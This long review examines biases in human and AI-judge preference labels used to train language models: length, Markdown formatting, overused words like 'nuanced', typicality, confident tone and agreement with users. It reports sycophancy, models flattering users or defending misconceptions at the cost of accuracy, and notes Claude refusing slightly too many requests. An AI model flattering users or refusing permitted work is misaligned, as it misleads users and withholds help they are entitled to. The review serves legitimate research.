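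In Findeis and colleagues' sample of 10,000 LMArena conversations, structured formatting had a strength of 0.17 and verbosity 0.16, while factual correctness had only 0.11. But the AI judge that measured these traits was much less reliable on correctness than on formatting or verbosity. Errors in measuring a trait usually make its effect look smaller, so the ranking may be due more to the judge's errors than to raters valuing style over accuracy.

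### Style control on LMArena

LMArena ranks models by user votes, so a preference for long or formatted answers can change which model comes first. In 2024, the high rank of GPT-4o-mini, which OpenAI had designed to be small and cheap, puzzled many people. *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena*, an article in the AI newsletter Interconnects, reported on a review of GPT-4o-mini's head-to-head comparisons, particularly those with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The review found that GPT-4o-mini had a distinctive style with many lists and line breaks, while Claude refused slightly too many requests.

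In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, introduced a correction called style control. The ordinary ranking uses a Bradley–Terry model in which each language model has one strength, s. Style control adds the differences between the two answers in length and in their Markdown headings, lists and bold text:

P(A preferred) = σ(s_A − s_B + γ·Δstyle)

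The regression estimates the models' strengths, s, and the style weights, γ, together. It can separate them because the style difference between any two models varies from prompt to prompt and each model faces many opponents. The site can then rank models by s alone, which estimates how they would rank if their answers had the same length and layout.

Suppose model X beats model Y in 60% of votes, and the usual differences in style add 0.3 to the log-odds of a vote for X. The log-odds of 60% are 0.41. Subtracting 0.3 leaves 0.11, a win rate of about 53%. X remains ahead of Y, but another model with plainer answers could now rank above X.

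After the correction for style, GPT-4o-mini fell in the ranking and Claude models rose, which fits the suspicion that style explained part of the gap between them. Lamparth and colleagues report that the correction reordered the models substantially and that length was a dominant style factor. This doesn't contradict the +19 points for Markdown, because Li and colleagues counted formatting elements separately, while Movva and colleagues measured one broad difference in appearance. A broad measure can capture an effect that is spread across separate counts.

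Style does not fully explain Claude's low rank. Movva and colleagues found that refusing a request lowered an answer's win rate on LMArena by 31 points, and most of that penalty remains after correcting for length and Markdown.

LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* describes how the site extended the method in 2025 to include the number of emoji and a five-level scale of sentiment, from very negative to very positive. The site, now called Arena, said it would add this control to every category of its leaderboard. It also warned that the analysis was observational. If positive answers also tend to be better, for example, the regression may attribute the effect of quality to sentiment.

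The same problem affects length. If a model writes longer answers because it covers more of the question, style control removes some of the benefit of that coverage from the model's estimated strength. The controlled ranking shows which model people would prefer if length and layout were equal. That may not be the model they would prefer to use, so the controlled ranking isn't simply a more accurate version of the ordinary one.

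LMArena's votes can also concern answers that ordinary users never see. When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, LMArena's users were voting on a related but different version. Findeis and colleagues gave the public version the same prompts and had an AI judge compare the two versions' answers. On a scale where 1 means the judge always picked the LMArena version, that version scored 0.97 for being more verbose and 0.96 for using more bold and italic text. The comparison shows how much two versions of one model can differ in style, but it can't explain why these two did.

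### Human raters and AI judges

AI judges also have preferences about length and layout. MultiPref allows these to be compared directly with people's preferences, because two experts, two non-experts and GPT-4-Turbo all labelled each of its pairs. The table shows how strongly each group preferred four traits. Where it gives two numbers, they come from two separate sets of labels.

| Trait | Human experts | Human non-experts | GPT-4-Turbo |
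|---|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.30, 0.32 | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.38 |
| More structured formatting | 0.22, 0.23 | 0.25, 0.26 | 0.29 |
| More bold and italics | 0.16, 0.15 | 0.16, 0.17 | 0.21 |
| More concise | −0.26, −0.27 | −0.31, −0.32 | −0.32 |

GPT-4-Turbo responded to layout more strongly than either group of people, but to length almost exactly as strongly as the non-experts. Findeis and colleagues suggest that AI judges may follow simpler rules than people, and non-experts simpler rules than experts. Another possible reason is that a language model also measured the traits. If two language models apply similar criteria for good structure, one model's choices will match the other's measurements better than a person's choices would.

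*PARIKSHA* found the opposite order for length, with people favouring longer answers slightly more than its AI judges did. The AI judges picked the longer answer about 60% of the time when the two answers differed by 40 to 100 words. Researchers therefore can't substitute an estimate from an AI judge for one from people, or assume that it errs in a known direction.

Corrections for the effect of length on an AI judge's choices are also incomplete. In an automated version of AlpacaEval, a language model compares the answers and a regression adjusts for length. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model's adjusted win rate still ranged from 23% to 29% when only the length it was told to write changed.

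### Bias or fuller content?

The HelpSteer3 guidelines tell raters that length should normally have no direct influence on their ratings, and much of the work on correcting reward models assumes the same. The opposing view is that longer answers often contain more of what the user needs. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) proposes a way to remove length from reward scores but leaves open whether human preferences should be independent of length. It notes that thorough explanations with evidence usually earn higher ratings than brief, vague ones, and that users sometimes ask for long answers.

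Lamparth and colleagues make the disagreement more precise by defining an attribute as spurious if, for a given prompt and with the other measured attributes held fixed, the expected true quality of an answer doesn't depend on it. Whether length is spurious then depends on what else the researcher has measured. Length may add nothing if the number of useful facts is measured, but if only tone and formatting are, length stands in for the number of facts and counts as relevant. The definition also refers to true quality, which labels reveal only indirectly. Lamparth and colleagues therefore conclude that preference data alone can't fully settle which attributes are spurious.

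Several findings support the view that raters reward content, not just length. In Chatbot Arena, answers that GPT-4o-mini judged to contain redundant information won only 39.7% of the time, and those it judged overly general and vague won 26.8%. Similarly, in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, length no longer helped when answers were repetitive.

Lamparth and colleagues also describe experiments by Bu and colleagues on reward models that had learned to ignore length. These models predicted human preferences less accurately, and on prompts where raters favoured the longer answer, the models' failure rate more than doubled. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because accuracy here means agreement with raters, so a model would also lose accuracy if it stopped copying a bad habit of the raters.

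Some evidence also points to bias. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji asked crowd workers, experts and language models to compare answers with deliberate flaws. Answers with factual errors were rated higher than answers that were too short. Some of the judges were language models, so the result isn't only about people, and an answer that is too short may leave out something essential. Still, a developer would rarely want a false answer to beat one that is only incomplete.

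Length can even be a sign of lower quality. Lamparth and colleagues cite research showing that language models tend to write more when uncertain, and that these verbose answers are worse than concise ones. They also cite OpenAI's 2020 work on summaries, in which human raters' preference for the trained model's summaries shrank once the researchers controlled for length.

In MultiPref, experts favoured verbose answers less than non-experts did, which is also slight evidence that raters are biased towards length. Experts should be at least as good at recognising useful content, so if longer answers won only because of their content, experts should have favoured them at least as much. But experts may have had other reasons for favouring them less, such as already knowing the background that a longer answer explains.

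Each explanation is probably right for some pairs. Raters seem to penalise length when the excess is easy to see, as with repetition, but this doesn't show that they check the rest of the answer for errors. A rater in a hurry could reward a long answer for seeming thorough and miss a subtle error in it.

### Comparisons that could separate the two

Most of the human evidence comes from answers that weren't written to test the effect of length, so length and content vary together. Matched pairs could separate them. For a question about how to store fresh bread, a researcher could pad a correct answer with empty sentences, then write another answer of the original length that contains an extra useful fact. Raters would choose the padded answer if they rely on length, and the one with the extra fact if they rely on content.

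| Pair | If raters reward content | If raters reward length itself |
|---|---|---|
| Same facts, but one answer has padding | The padded answer ties or loses | The padded answer wins |
| Same length, but one answer has more useful facts | The fuller answer wins | The votes split evenly |
| Short correct answer against a longer one with an error | The correct answer wins | The longer answer wins |

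The third pair is less decisive than the others. A rater who cares about content but misses the error could also vote for the longer answer, so the researcher would have to ask raters whether they noticed it. The researcher would also need to test several amounts of padding, because raters would probably notice and reject ten empty sentences but might mistake one or two for thoroughness.

*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) studies AI judges, but its prompts could also help test how length and content each affect human raters. Some prompts tell a model to cover every relevant aspect in detail, and others tell it to write answers that contradict established facts or rest on flawed logic. Researchers could ask human raters to compare detailed answers with illogical ones of the same length, and then vary the length within each type.

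Researchers can also use existing answers to study the effect of length if they measure quality separately from preference. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) does this for answers to clinical cases, with a rubric that includes accuracy and harmlessness. The winning answers were systematically longer, but answers with higher preference scores tended to score lower on the safety-critical parts of the rubric. The same analysis would work for labels from people or from AI judges, as long as researchers analysed the two kinds of label separately. If human raters still favoured longer answers when rubric scores were equal, the preference would have to come from length itself or from some benefit the rubric missed.

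Another test is whether raters' preference for length changes with the user's request. Raters who value content should favour a long answer when the user asks for a full explanation and a short one when the user wants a single date or a yes or no. If they preferred longer answers just as strongly in both cases, their preference would be hard to explain as a judgement about what the user needed.

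## Word choice, complexity and familiarity

Language models use some words far more often than people do. The best-known English examples are "delve" and "intricate". Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, identified 21 such words in the abstracts of biomedical papers. Each became more common between 2020 and 2024 without an obvious explanation in science or world events, and ChatGPT-3.5 used each more than human authors did. One possible cause is that raters prefer answers containing these words. Raters' instructions rarely mention vocabulary, so this preference would be a hidden criterion. It could mean that raters like difficult vocabulary or that they like familiar phrasing, and a developer would need to know which.

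### Finding the words that training promotes

*Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) first compares two versions of Llama 3.2, a small model from Meta. The Base version had been trained only to continue text, while the Instruct version had also had further training, including direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on pairwise labels without a separate reward model. The researchers gave both versions the first halves of 9,853 abstracts from 2020 to complete, and each version generated over two million words.

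"Nuanced" increased the most, from 0.6 uses per million words in the Base version to 51.4 in the Instruct version. "Firstly", "reliance", "generalizability" and "underscore" were also near the top. The Instruct version used 814 words significantly more often than the Base version, and it used 813 of them more often than the human authors had in the original second halves. The exact percentage increases are less reliable, because 0.6 per million is only one or two uses in the whole collection. The list also contains accidents such as "radar", which appears because a few abstracts were about radar and only the Instruct version kept to the topic.

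This comparison can't show that raters caused the increase, because the Instruct version had also learned from example answers. Juzek and Ward think those examples are an unlikely cause, but *The One-Word Census* (2026), which compares one-word answers from 105 models, gives some reason to doubt that. Its researchers sampled several open models after each stage of training and found that learning from examples moved these models further towards the other models' usual answers than any later stage did. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the share of answers that matched the most common choice rose from 23% to 54% at that stage. Choosing one word is very different from writing an abstract, but the result shows that a model's word choice can shift a great deal before preference training begins.

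### Thirty pairs of abstracts

To test whether people prefer the promoted words, Juzek and Ward had GPT-4o reduce 50 abstracts to keywords, then had Llama Instruct write 500 new versions of each. They kept the 8,710 versions that were 90 to 110 words long and contained none of the 21 words from their earlier study. They excluded those words because many readers now associate them with AI.

The researchers scored each word by dividing its percentage increase from Base to Instruct by 1,000, then added up the scores of all the words in each version. Each use of "nuanced" adds 8.3, "underscore" adds 2.8, and "of" adds almost nothing. For each abstract, they paired the highest-scoring version with the lowest-scoring one. They then selected the 30 pairs with the largest score gaps, keeping the two versions in each pair similar in length. The high-scoring versions averaged 7.2 points and 105 words,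 and the low-scoring versions averaged 1.7 points and 104 words.

The researchers recruited 400 people through Prolific, a website for finding study participants. AI companies often hire raters in the Global South, so the researchers chose countries there where English is official or widely used. About 90% of the participants were from Africa and the rest from Southeast Asia, and their average age was 30. Each was asked to judge 20 pairs, shown side by side in random order, and say which version they preferred overall. The researchers then excluded 187 people, 158 of them for failing attention checks. This left 4,039 votes, or about 135 per pair.

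The word-rich version won 52.4% of the votes, a win-rate effect of 4.8 percentage points. The departure from an even split was statistically significant (chi-square = 9.4, p < 0.01), but the effect was only about a quarter of that of Markdown formatting on LMArena. The researchers picked extreme versions from a large pool, so the smaller differences in vocabulary between two ordinary answers would probably matter even less.

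### Is 52.4% different from chance?

The chi-square test treats all 4,039 votes as independent. If they were, the standard error would be 0.8 percentage points and the result would be about three standard errors above an even split. But the votes are clustered, with about 135 on each pair of texts. Juzek and Ward also had Llama write the two versions separately from the same keywords instead of swapping words within a fixed text, so one version might be clearer or more complete for reasons unrelated to its vocabulary score. With only 30 pairs, a few such differences could move the overall result by two percentage points.

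The researchers also fitted a mixed-effects model to allow for this clustering. It estimated the share of votes for the word-rich version at 0.524 (z = 33.20, p < 0.001). A z-value is how many standard errors separate an estimate from the value it is tested against. A value as large as 33 makes sense only if the test compared 0.524 with zero, in which case a tie would have given a z-value of about 32. The result therefore appears to show only that the word-rich version's share of votes was above zero.

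The estimate should be compared with 0.5, which represents an even split. Dividing 0.524 by 33.20 gives a standard error of about 0.016, so the estimate is only 1.5 standard errors above chance, with a 95% confidence interval of about 49% to 56%. If raters had no preference, a result at least this far from an even split would occur about one time in eight. The paper does not make this comparison, but it can be calculated from the published figures.

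| Basis for the standard error | Standard error | Distance of 52.4% from chance |
|---|---|---|
| All votes are independent | 0.008 | 3.1 standard errors |
| The mixed model's z-value | 0.016 | 1.5 standard errors |
| The reported variance between raters alone | 0.022 | 1.1 standard errors |

The last row has a further problem, because the model's standard error doesn't fit its reported variances. The variance between pairs is 0.006. With 30 pairs and 4,039 votes, this gives a standard error of √(0.006/30 + 0.25/4039), or about 0.016, which already accounts for the model's total. But the reported variance between raters is 0.104, which, spread over the 213 remaining participants, would add a standard error of 0.022 by itself, more than the total. One of these figures may be on a different scale or contain a mistake. Either way, the result is much weaker than the chi-square test suggests once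 the structure of the data is taken into account.

The best estimate is still that raters slightly prefer the words, and the votes in this experiment did favor them. But the experiment can't establish that raters would show the same preference with 30 other pairs.

### "Nuanced" and "delve"

After seeing the results, Juzek and Ward noticed that the word-rich version won only 46.6% of votes when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% when it didn't. These figures and the overall average imply that about 8 of the 30 pairs contained the word. Those pairs also had the largest score gaps, because "nuanced" adds so much to the score. If the score measured something raters liked, they should have preferred the word-rich version most strongly in those pairs.

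The researchers suggest that "nuanced" may have stood out and put participants off. Without those pairs, the result would be about 2.4 standard errors above chance, by the same arithmetic. But the researchers had not planned to separate them, and almost any set of 30 pairs can be divided afterwards so that one part looks stronger. A new experiment would have to confirm the difference.

Juzek and Ward's earlier study had found something similar. In it, 201 people from India compared abstracts that ChatGPT-3.5 had written with and without words from the list of 21. Slightly more of the 607 votes went to the abstracts without the words, but the difference was not significant. When the other version had "delve" in its first sentence, the abstracts without the words won about 58% of the votes. In the remaining pairs, the abstracts with the words were ahead by a margin that could easily be chance.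 The design also put the abstracts with the words at a disadvantage, because ChatGPT had been told to use four words picked at random. Juzek and Ward point out that having to include "surpasses" makes an abstract worse if the research doesn't surpass anything.

Participants may have disliked "delve" and "nuanced" because they recognised them as typical of AI. If so, they must have been reacting to those particular words, because raters do not always penalise text that sounds like AI. In *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), 100 people compared AI answers with answers from a real online platform. They judged the AI's direct answers less human-like in 93.3% of comparisons but preferred them in 60.4%. These participants made both judgements on the same screen, so one may have affected the other, but the results are still hard to reconcile with a general dislike of AI writing.

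### Age, dialect or skimming

If raters do prefer the promoted words, their age may be one of several reasons. Raters tend to be young, and almost all the overused words were already becoming more common before language models spread. Raters may like words that their generation uses more than older readers do. Juzek and Ward suggest that language models would then be speeding up an ordinary change in the language. Their participants were mostly young, but the paper does not compare the votes of younger and older people.

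Some commentators have suggested a second explanation, that "delve" is common in Nigerian English and African raters passed it on to ChatGPT. Juzek and Ward checked a collection of texts from different varieties of English and did not find the 21 words to be especially common in any of them. But the collection has only about a million words for most varieties. A word that occurs five times per million would appear about five times in each of these, so a moderate regional difference could go unnoticed.

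Evidence from other languages also counts against dialect as the main cause. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) describes a study in which Juzek compared GPT-4.1's writing with human text in 34 languages. In 24 of them, the model overused a verb meaning roughly "emphasize". Nigerian English can't directly explain this overuse in so many languages, although a model might learn the pattern in English and carry it over to the others.

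The remaining explanation is that raters skim unfamiliar text and treat certain words as signs of quality. This fits many rating tasks. For example, a person without medical training can't easily tell which of two biomedical abstracts describes the better study, but can tell at once which sounds more professional. If this explanation is right, the preference should weaken when raters know the subject or have more time.

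Juzek and Ward discarded votes cast in less than 40% of an estimated minimum reading time. For two abstracts of about 750 characters each, that threshold is roughly 15 seconds, so participants could read very selectively and still have their votes counted. The researchers could use the same data to check whether faster votes favoured the word-rich version more.

Skimming seems the most plausible of these explanations, because it doesn't require raters to have unusual tastes. But the experiment can't confirm it, because nearly all the participants were from one continent, most were young, and all read the same kind of technical text. Telling the explanations apart would require participants from several regions and age groups, including some biomedical researchers.

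### Why long words can count against a writer

Older research points the other way. In *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, Oppenheimer (2006) asked whether long words make a writer seem more intelligent. Of 110 Stanford undergraduates, 86.4% admitted to having used complicated language to make an essay sound more valid or intelligent.

In his first experiment, Oppenheimer took excerpts from six personal statements for graduate school. He made a highly complex version of each by replacing every noun, verb and adjective with its longest synonym in Microsoft Word's thesaurus, and a moderately complex version by replacing every third one. Each of 71 students read one excerpt, decided whether to admit the applicant, and rated their confidence in the decision. On a scale from −7 (certain rejection) to +7 (certain admission), the original versions averaged 0.67,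 the moderately complex ones −0.17 and the highly complex ones −2.1.

Replacing words by a mechanical rule can produce bad writing, so the lower ratings may not have been due to word length. Oppenheimer therefore tried two other approaches. In one, 39 students read either a simpler or a more complex published translation of the same paragraph by Descartes. Those who read the simpler translation rated the author as more intelligent, whether or not they knew who he was. In the other, Oppenheimer mechanically replaced the long words in a sociology dissertation abstract with shorter ones, and ratings of the author's intelligence still rose from 4.26 to 4.80 out of 7.

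Oppenheimer attributes the results to processing fluency, which is how easy a text feels to read. Earlier research had found that people tend to judge easily processed statements as more likely to be true, and he proposes that readers also take ease as a sign of an intelligent author. This is supported by the finding that students rated an essay's author as less intelligent when the font was hard to read. However, they rated the author as more intelligent when the text was faint because the printer was low on toner. The students could see that the printer was at fault, and Oppenheimer thinks they overcorrected for it.

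The results all point in the same direction, but the evidence is statistically weaker than the paper claims. The test statistic for the admissions essays corresponds to a p-value of about 0.09, but the paper reports it as below 0.05. The font experiment's p-value is below 0.05 only with a one-tailed test, which counts only evidence in the predicted direction. All the participants were Stanford students, and no experiment had more than 85.

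There are several ways to reconcile these results with a preference for scholarly vocabulary:

- **The words may fit.** Oppenheimer's substitutions were meant to be needless. Llama chose its words while composing the abstract, so they usually suited the sentence. Oppenheimer himself expects a long word to help when it is the most precise one available.
- **The words may not be difficult.** Juzek and Ward's score measures how much training promoted a word, not how complex it is. "Firstly" and "secondly" both score highly, and they may make an abstract easier to follow.
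- **The task is different.** Oppenheimer's students read one version and judged its author. Raters see two answers and choose the one they prefer, so they can compare vocabulary directly. Seeing both could make them more impressed by technical language, or make it more obvious that the long words add nothing.

Readers' expectations could also matter. Oppenheimer suggests that experts may find their own field's jargon easy to read and take its absence as a sign that the writer is an outsider. Non-experts might similarly expect a scientific abstract to sound scholarly. His dissertation experiment is some evidence against this, because simpler words improved ratings even in academic writing.

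### A preference for familiar text

If readers like text that is easy to process, they should also like text that resembles what they have read before. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that raters do prefer familiar text, and they call this typicality bias. Suppose a user asks for a joke about coffee, and one answer is an old pun about a coffee that got "mugged" while the other describes cold brew as coffee that took a gap year. Even if the jokes were equally good, typicality bias would make raters more likely to choose the pun.

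To measure how typical an answer is, the researchers use a base language model, one without preference training. The model assigns a probability to each successive word or word fragment, given the prompt and everything before it. The average logarithm of these probabilities is high for predictable text and low for surprising text. The researchers then describe the reward as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α·log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

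Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, r_true is the answer's real usefulness, π_ref is the answer's probability under the base model, and ε is noise. If α is positive, raters rate typical text higher than its usefulness justifies.

The main test uses HelpSteer, an earlier NVIDIA dataset in which raters scored single answers for correctness, overall helpfulness and other qualities. Zhang and colleagues formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, then used a Bradley–Terry regression to test whether the more typical answer had the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated α at 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5. Both estimates are clearly above zero, with standard errors of 0.07 that allow for clustering in the data.

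With Llama as the base model, an answer's chance of having the higher helpfulness rating rises from about 41% when it is one standard deviation less typical than its rival to 59% when it is one standard deviation more typical, an increase of 17 points before rounding. With GLM, the increase is 19 points. The researchers also analysed 28,283 pairs, controlling for correctness instead of requiring it to be equal. The estimates of α were slightly lower, but the increase was 28 or 29 points because typicality varied more among these pairs.

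This effect is several times larger than the one Juzek and Ward found, but the test doesn't isolate familiarity because *Verbalized Sampling* controls only for correctness. Two answers rated equally correct can still differ in usefulness. An incoherent or off-topic answer is improbable given the prompt, and raters are right to find it less helpful. Length could also contribute, because the later words of a long answer are often easier to predict from the earlier ones. HelpSteer's raters also scored coherence, complexity and verbosity, so researchers could add these as controls.

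The dataset also lacks direct comparisons. Each "preference" in the main test is the difference between two separate ratings, so raters might have chosen differently if they had seen the answers side by side. A second test uses existing preference datasets, but without controls. It counts how often a base model gives the preferred answer the higher probability. For OpenAI's human comparisons of summaries, the figure was between 52% and 56%, depending on the model. This predicts preferences about as weakly as always choosing the longer answer does in other datasets.

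Readers with specialist training may have different tastes from general readers. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) collected 10,920 pairwise judgements of literary excerpts. When the AI was only prompted, 28 readers with a postgraduate degree in creative writing strongly preferred excerpts by human writers, while 516 general readers favoured the AI's excerpts for writing quality. The study did not measure how typical the prose was, but if the AI's was more conventional, the appeal of conventional prose depended heavily on the reader.

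### What a better test would need

The evidence that word complexity itself changes pairwise labels is weak. Juzek and Ward tested words that training promotes, many of which are not complex, and found an effect they could not clearly distinguish from chance. Oppenheimer tested complexity and found that long words lowered ratings, but the participants were rating authors, not comparing answers. The evidence for familiarity is statistically stronger but may partly reflect coherence and relevance. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* is a closer test because its researchers varied the complexity of answers.

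No one appears to have directly replicated Juzek and Ward's 2025 experiment, and later papers disagree about how much their research has established. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* credits them with concluding that preference training is the most likely source of words such as "delve". *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026), which examines why language models overuse one rhetorical figure, cites their earlier study as leaving the question open. It says human feedback is probably the decisive cause of this overuse, but acknowledges inferring this from research on single words.

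A stronger experiment would use pairs of answers that differ only in individual words, and would vary complexity and familiarity separately. For example, "information" is long but familiar, while "eke" is short but rare. If raters penalised rare words whatever their length, familiarity would better explain their choices. If they preferred long words to equally familiar short ones, complexity would be the better explanation.

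The number of pairs matters more than the number of votes on each. If the true share is 52.4% and pairs vary as much as Juzek and Ward report, an experiment would need about 250 pairs with 20 votes each to have an 80% chance of detecting the preference, ignoring differences between raters. That is 5,000 votes, only about a quarter more than they collected on their 30 pairs.

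## Confidence, agreement and citations as substitutes for checking

A rater who can't judge a biomedical abstract may rely on its vocabulary instead. Many factual answers are also hard to judge. To check an answer about a tax deadline, raters must know the subject or spend several minutes looking it up, but they notice the answer's tone immediately. They may therefore judge correctness by a cue, an easily seen attribute that usually accompanies correct answers. Researchers have studied confident wording, agreement with the user's views, and citations as possible cues.

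Cues like confidence can affect ratings even when they aren't in the instructions, because raters use them to judge the criteria that are. For example, a rater told to prefer the more accurate answer may choose the more confident one because it seems more accurate, and believe that they have followed the instructions exactly.

### How a cue can outweigh what a rater knows

Suppose two answers contradict each other and exactly one is correct. In the rater's experience, the more confident of two such answers is right 70% of the time. A rater who knows nothing about the subject should then choose the confident answer. A rater who knows a little should combine that knowledge with the cue. If the two are independent, their log-odds add up:

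log-odds that the confident answer is right = log-odds from knowledge + log-odds from the cue

The confidence cue adds log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, to the log-odds that the confident answer is right. A rater who is 60% sure from their own knowledge that the hesitant answer is right starts at −0.41. The sum is 0.44, or a 61% chance that the confident answer is right, so the rater switches to it. A rater who is 90% sure starts at −2.20 and stays with the hesitant answer, but is now 79% sure.

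Both raters have reasoned well, but relying on the same cue still harms the labels, because it leads raters to make the same mistakes. Collecting more votes makes the labels more accurate when the cue favors the correct answer, but less accurate when it favors the wrong one. Suppose each rater has a 40% chance of choosing the correct answer when the confident answer is wrong. A majority vote of five raters will be correct only 32% of the time. On pairs where each rater has a 70% chance of being right, the same vote raises accuracy to 84%.

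### Confident wording and missed errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo tested the effect of confident wording in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* and knew of no earlier test of this kind on language models' answers. They began by asking how much errors matter to raters at all. They collected 900 summaries of news articles, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them by four language models and the rest by people. One group of crowd workers marked whether each text contained any of ten kinds of error:

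- harmful content
- mistakes in grammar or spelling
- acting as if the chatbot were a person
- repetition
- refusal of a reasonable request
- wrong format or length
- irrelevance
- factual error
- misrepresentation of information in the request
- self-contradiction

A separate group, who had not seen this list, scored the same texts from 1 to 5 for overall quality, using whatever criteria they thought important.

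The researchers then predicted the quality scores from the marked errors. Refusals lowered the scores most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the request lowered them much less. Raters can only penalise errors they notice, so this doesn't show that they care little about truth. They also agreed least about factual errors (0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) and most about refusals (0.94), so noise probably shrank the estimate for factual errors more than the estimate for refusals.

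In the second part, the researchers varied the tone by giving each model a hidden instruction to answer either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively, as if very knowledgeable. Other instructions asked for simple or technical language, and some answers had no style instruction. One group of crowd workers scored the quality of these 1,500 answers, another marked errors, and a third rated how assertive and complex they were. The researchers then carefully checked 300 answers themselves for each kind of error, to estimate the true rates. The table shows the share of answers with factual errors, excluding refusals.

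| Instruction to the model | Marked by crowd workers | Found by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Technical language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

As the tone became more confident, the researchers found more factual errors and the crowd workers marked fewer. The crowd workers marked errors at more than half the researchers' rate in cautious answers, about a fifth of it in ordinary ones and less than a tenth in authoritative ones. Misrepresentations of the request followed a similar pattern. The crowd workers marked them in 2.6% of authoritative answers, while the researchers found them in 19.3%.

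The instructions told the crowd workers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. But the workers earned £0.60 per pair of answers, and their median pay was over £13 an hour, so a typical worker spent less than three minutes checking two answers for seven kinds of error each. Workers could rarely check every claim in that time.

Another result suggests that tone may affect ratings through the rater's general impression. The researchers sometimes showed raters an answer the same model had written to an unrelated request. Raters correctly called these answers irrelevant, but they also marked them as containing more factual errors and self-contradictions, neither of which depends on the request. The researchers suspect that raters form an overall opinion early and let it influence their specific judgements.

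Technical language did not hide factual errors in the same way. Crowd workers marked nearly as many errors in technical answers as in simple ones, even though the researchers found fewer in the technical answers. Technical answers received slightly higher quality scores, but the vocabulary may not have been the reason, because raters also tended to find complex answers more assertive.

The experiment has several weaknesses. The instructions changed the content of the answers as well as their style. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model with the cautious instruction replied that it didn't know much about sloe gin and explained how to make ordinary gin. Cautious answers also tended to be shorter and made fewer factual claims that could be wrong. This may explain why the researchers found fewer errors in them, but makes it more surprising that the crowd workers marked more. The researchers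 themselves checked only 300 answers. If they split these evenly among the five instructions, the difference between 12.5% and 24.6% is about eight answers. They also acknowledge that their judgements were not strictly unbiased. The answers came from models of 2023, such as Falcon 40B and Llama 2, so the percentages are out of date, although a better model's errors might be even harder for a rater to find.

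Answers rated as more confident also received higher quality scores, with a correlation of 0.68. Part of that correlation may come from the wording of the question. The researchers asked the third group how "assertive and persuasive" each answer was, and a good answer is usually persuasive whatever its tone.

### Errors and admitted limits in real votes

If raters take confidence as a sign of correctness, they should dislike answers that admit ignorance. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, found this dislike among users of Chatbot Arena. They sampled 5,240 comparisons, balanced across ten kinds of request plus a set of unsafe ones, and measured 29 properties of the answers, nearly all of them using GPT-4-Turbo. They then used a regression to estimate how often an answer would win if it did better than its rival on one property and equally well on the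 rest. Admitting limits was among the three least-liked properties in all nine groups of requests that the paper highlights.

However, an answer that admits its limits often fails to do what the user asked. Admitting limits also ranked near the bottom in GPT-4-Turbo's own votes for creative writing and unclear requests. The result therefore doesn't show that people would penalise a full answer for mentioning that one detail is uncertain.

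Li and colleagues also estimated how often the answer with fewer errors would win, other things being equal (see the table).

| Fewer errors that are… | People | GPT-4-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 62.9% | 76.2% |
| Moderate | 52.5% | 58.0% |
| Minor | 49.0% | 50.1% |

The researchers conclude that people are less sensitive to errors than GPT-4-Turbo is. But GPT-4-Turbo also identified the errors, which may explain part of the gap, as with the traits in MultiPref. Four of the researchers checked a sample of its work and agreed with 85.1% of its judgements about errors, so some of the "errors" people ignored may not have been errors. The contrast within the first column is more informative. People usually rejected an answer with a severe error, but moderate and minor errors made almost no difference to their votes. We can't tell from the votes whether people missed these errors or decided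 they didn't matter.

### Agreement with the user

Raters who share the user's view may prefer an answer that agrees with it, either because they enjoy seeing the view confirmed or because they think such an answer is more likely to be true. Models trained on these preferences may agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, which researchers usually call sycophancy.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for the origin of sycophancy in 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, including truthfulness, friendliness and agreement with the user's beliefs, biases and preferences. Using these features, the researchers correctly predicted 71.3% of new choices by the raters, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the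 same data.

Agreement with the user was consistently one of the strongest predictors of which answer raters preferred, although they also favoured truthful answers. In some versions of the analysis, an authoritative tone was an even stronger predictor. No single feature had a large effect. With everything else equal, an answer with one feature in its favour would win at most about 56% of the time, 12 points more often than the other answer.

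Agreement may rank high partly because Sharma and colleagues combined two features, agreement with what the user had stated and with what the user had implied, which gave it an advantage over features they counted once. Their definition also covers the user's preferences, so it includes more than flattery. For example, a good answer to a user who asks for a vegetarian recipe will respect that preference.

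The researchers therefore also tested agreement with falsehoods. They collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that people should wait 24 hours before reporting someone missing. In each prompt, a user stated a misconception and asked for a comment. One answer corrected the user and explained the mistake, while the other defended the misconception as convincingly as possible. To produce the defense, the researchers had a language model write 4,096 versions and used a reward model to pick the best. Five crowd workers judged each pair without internet access.

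The crowd workers tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably for misconceptions Anthropic's Claude 2 had rated more plausible. A reward model tested in the same paper preferred the false answer to a bare correction 95% of the time. For the most plausible misconceptions, it preferred the false answer to a full explanation 45% of the time.

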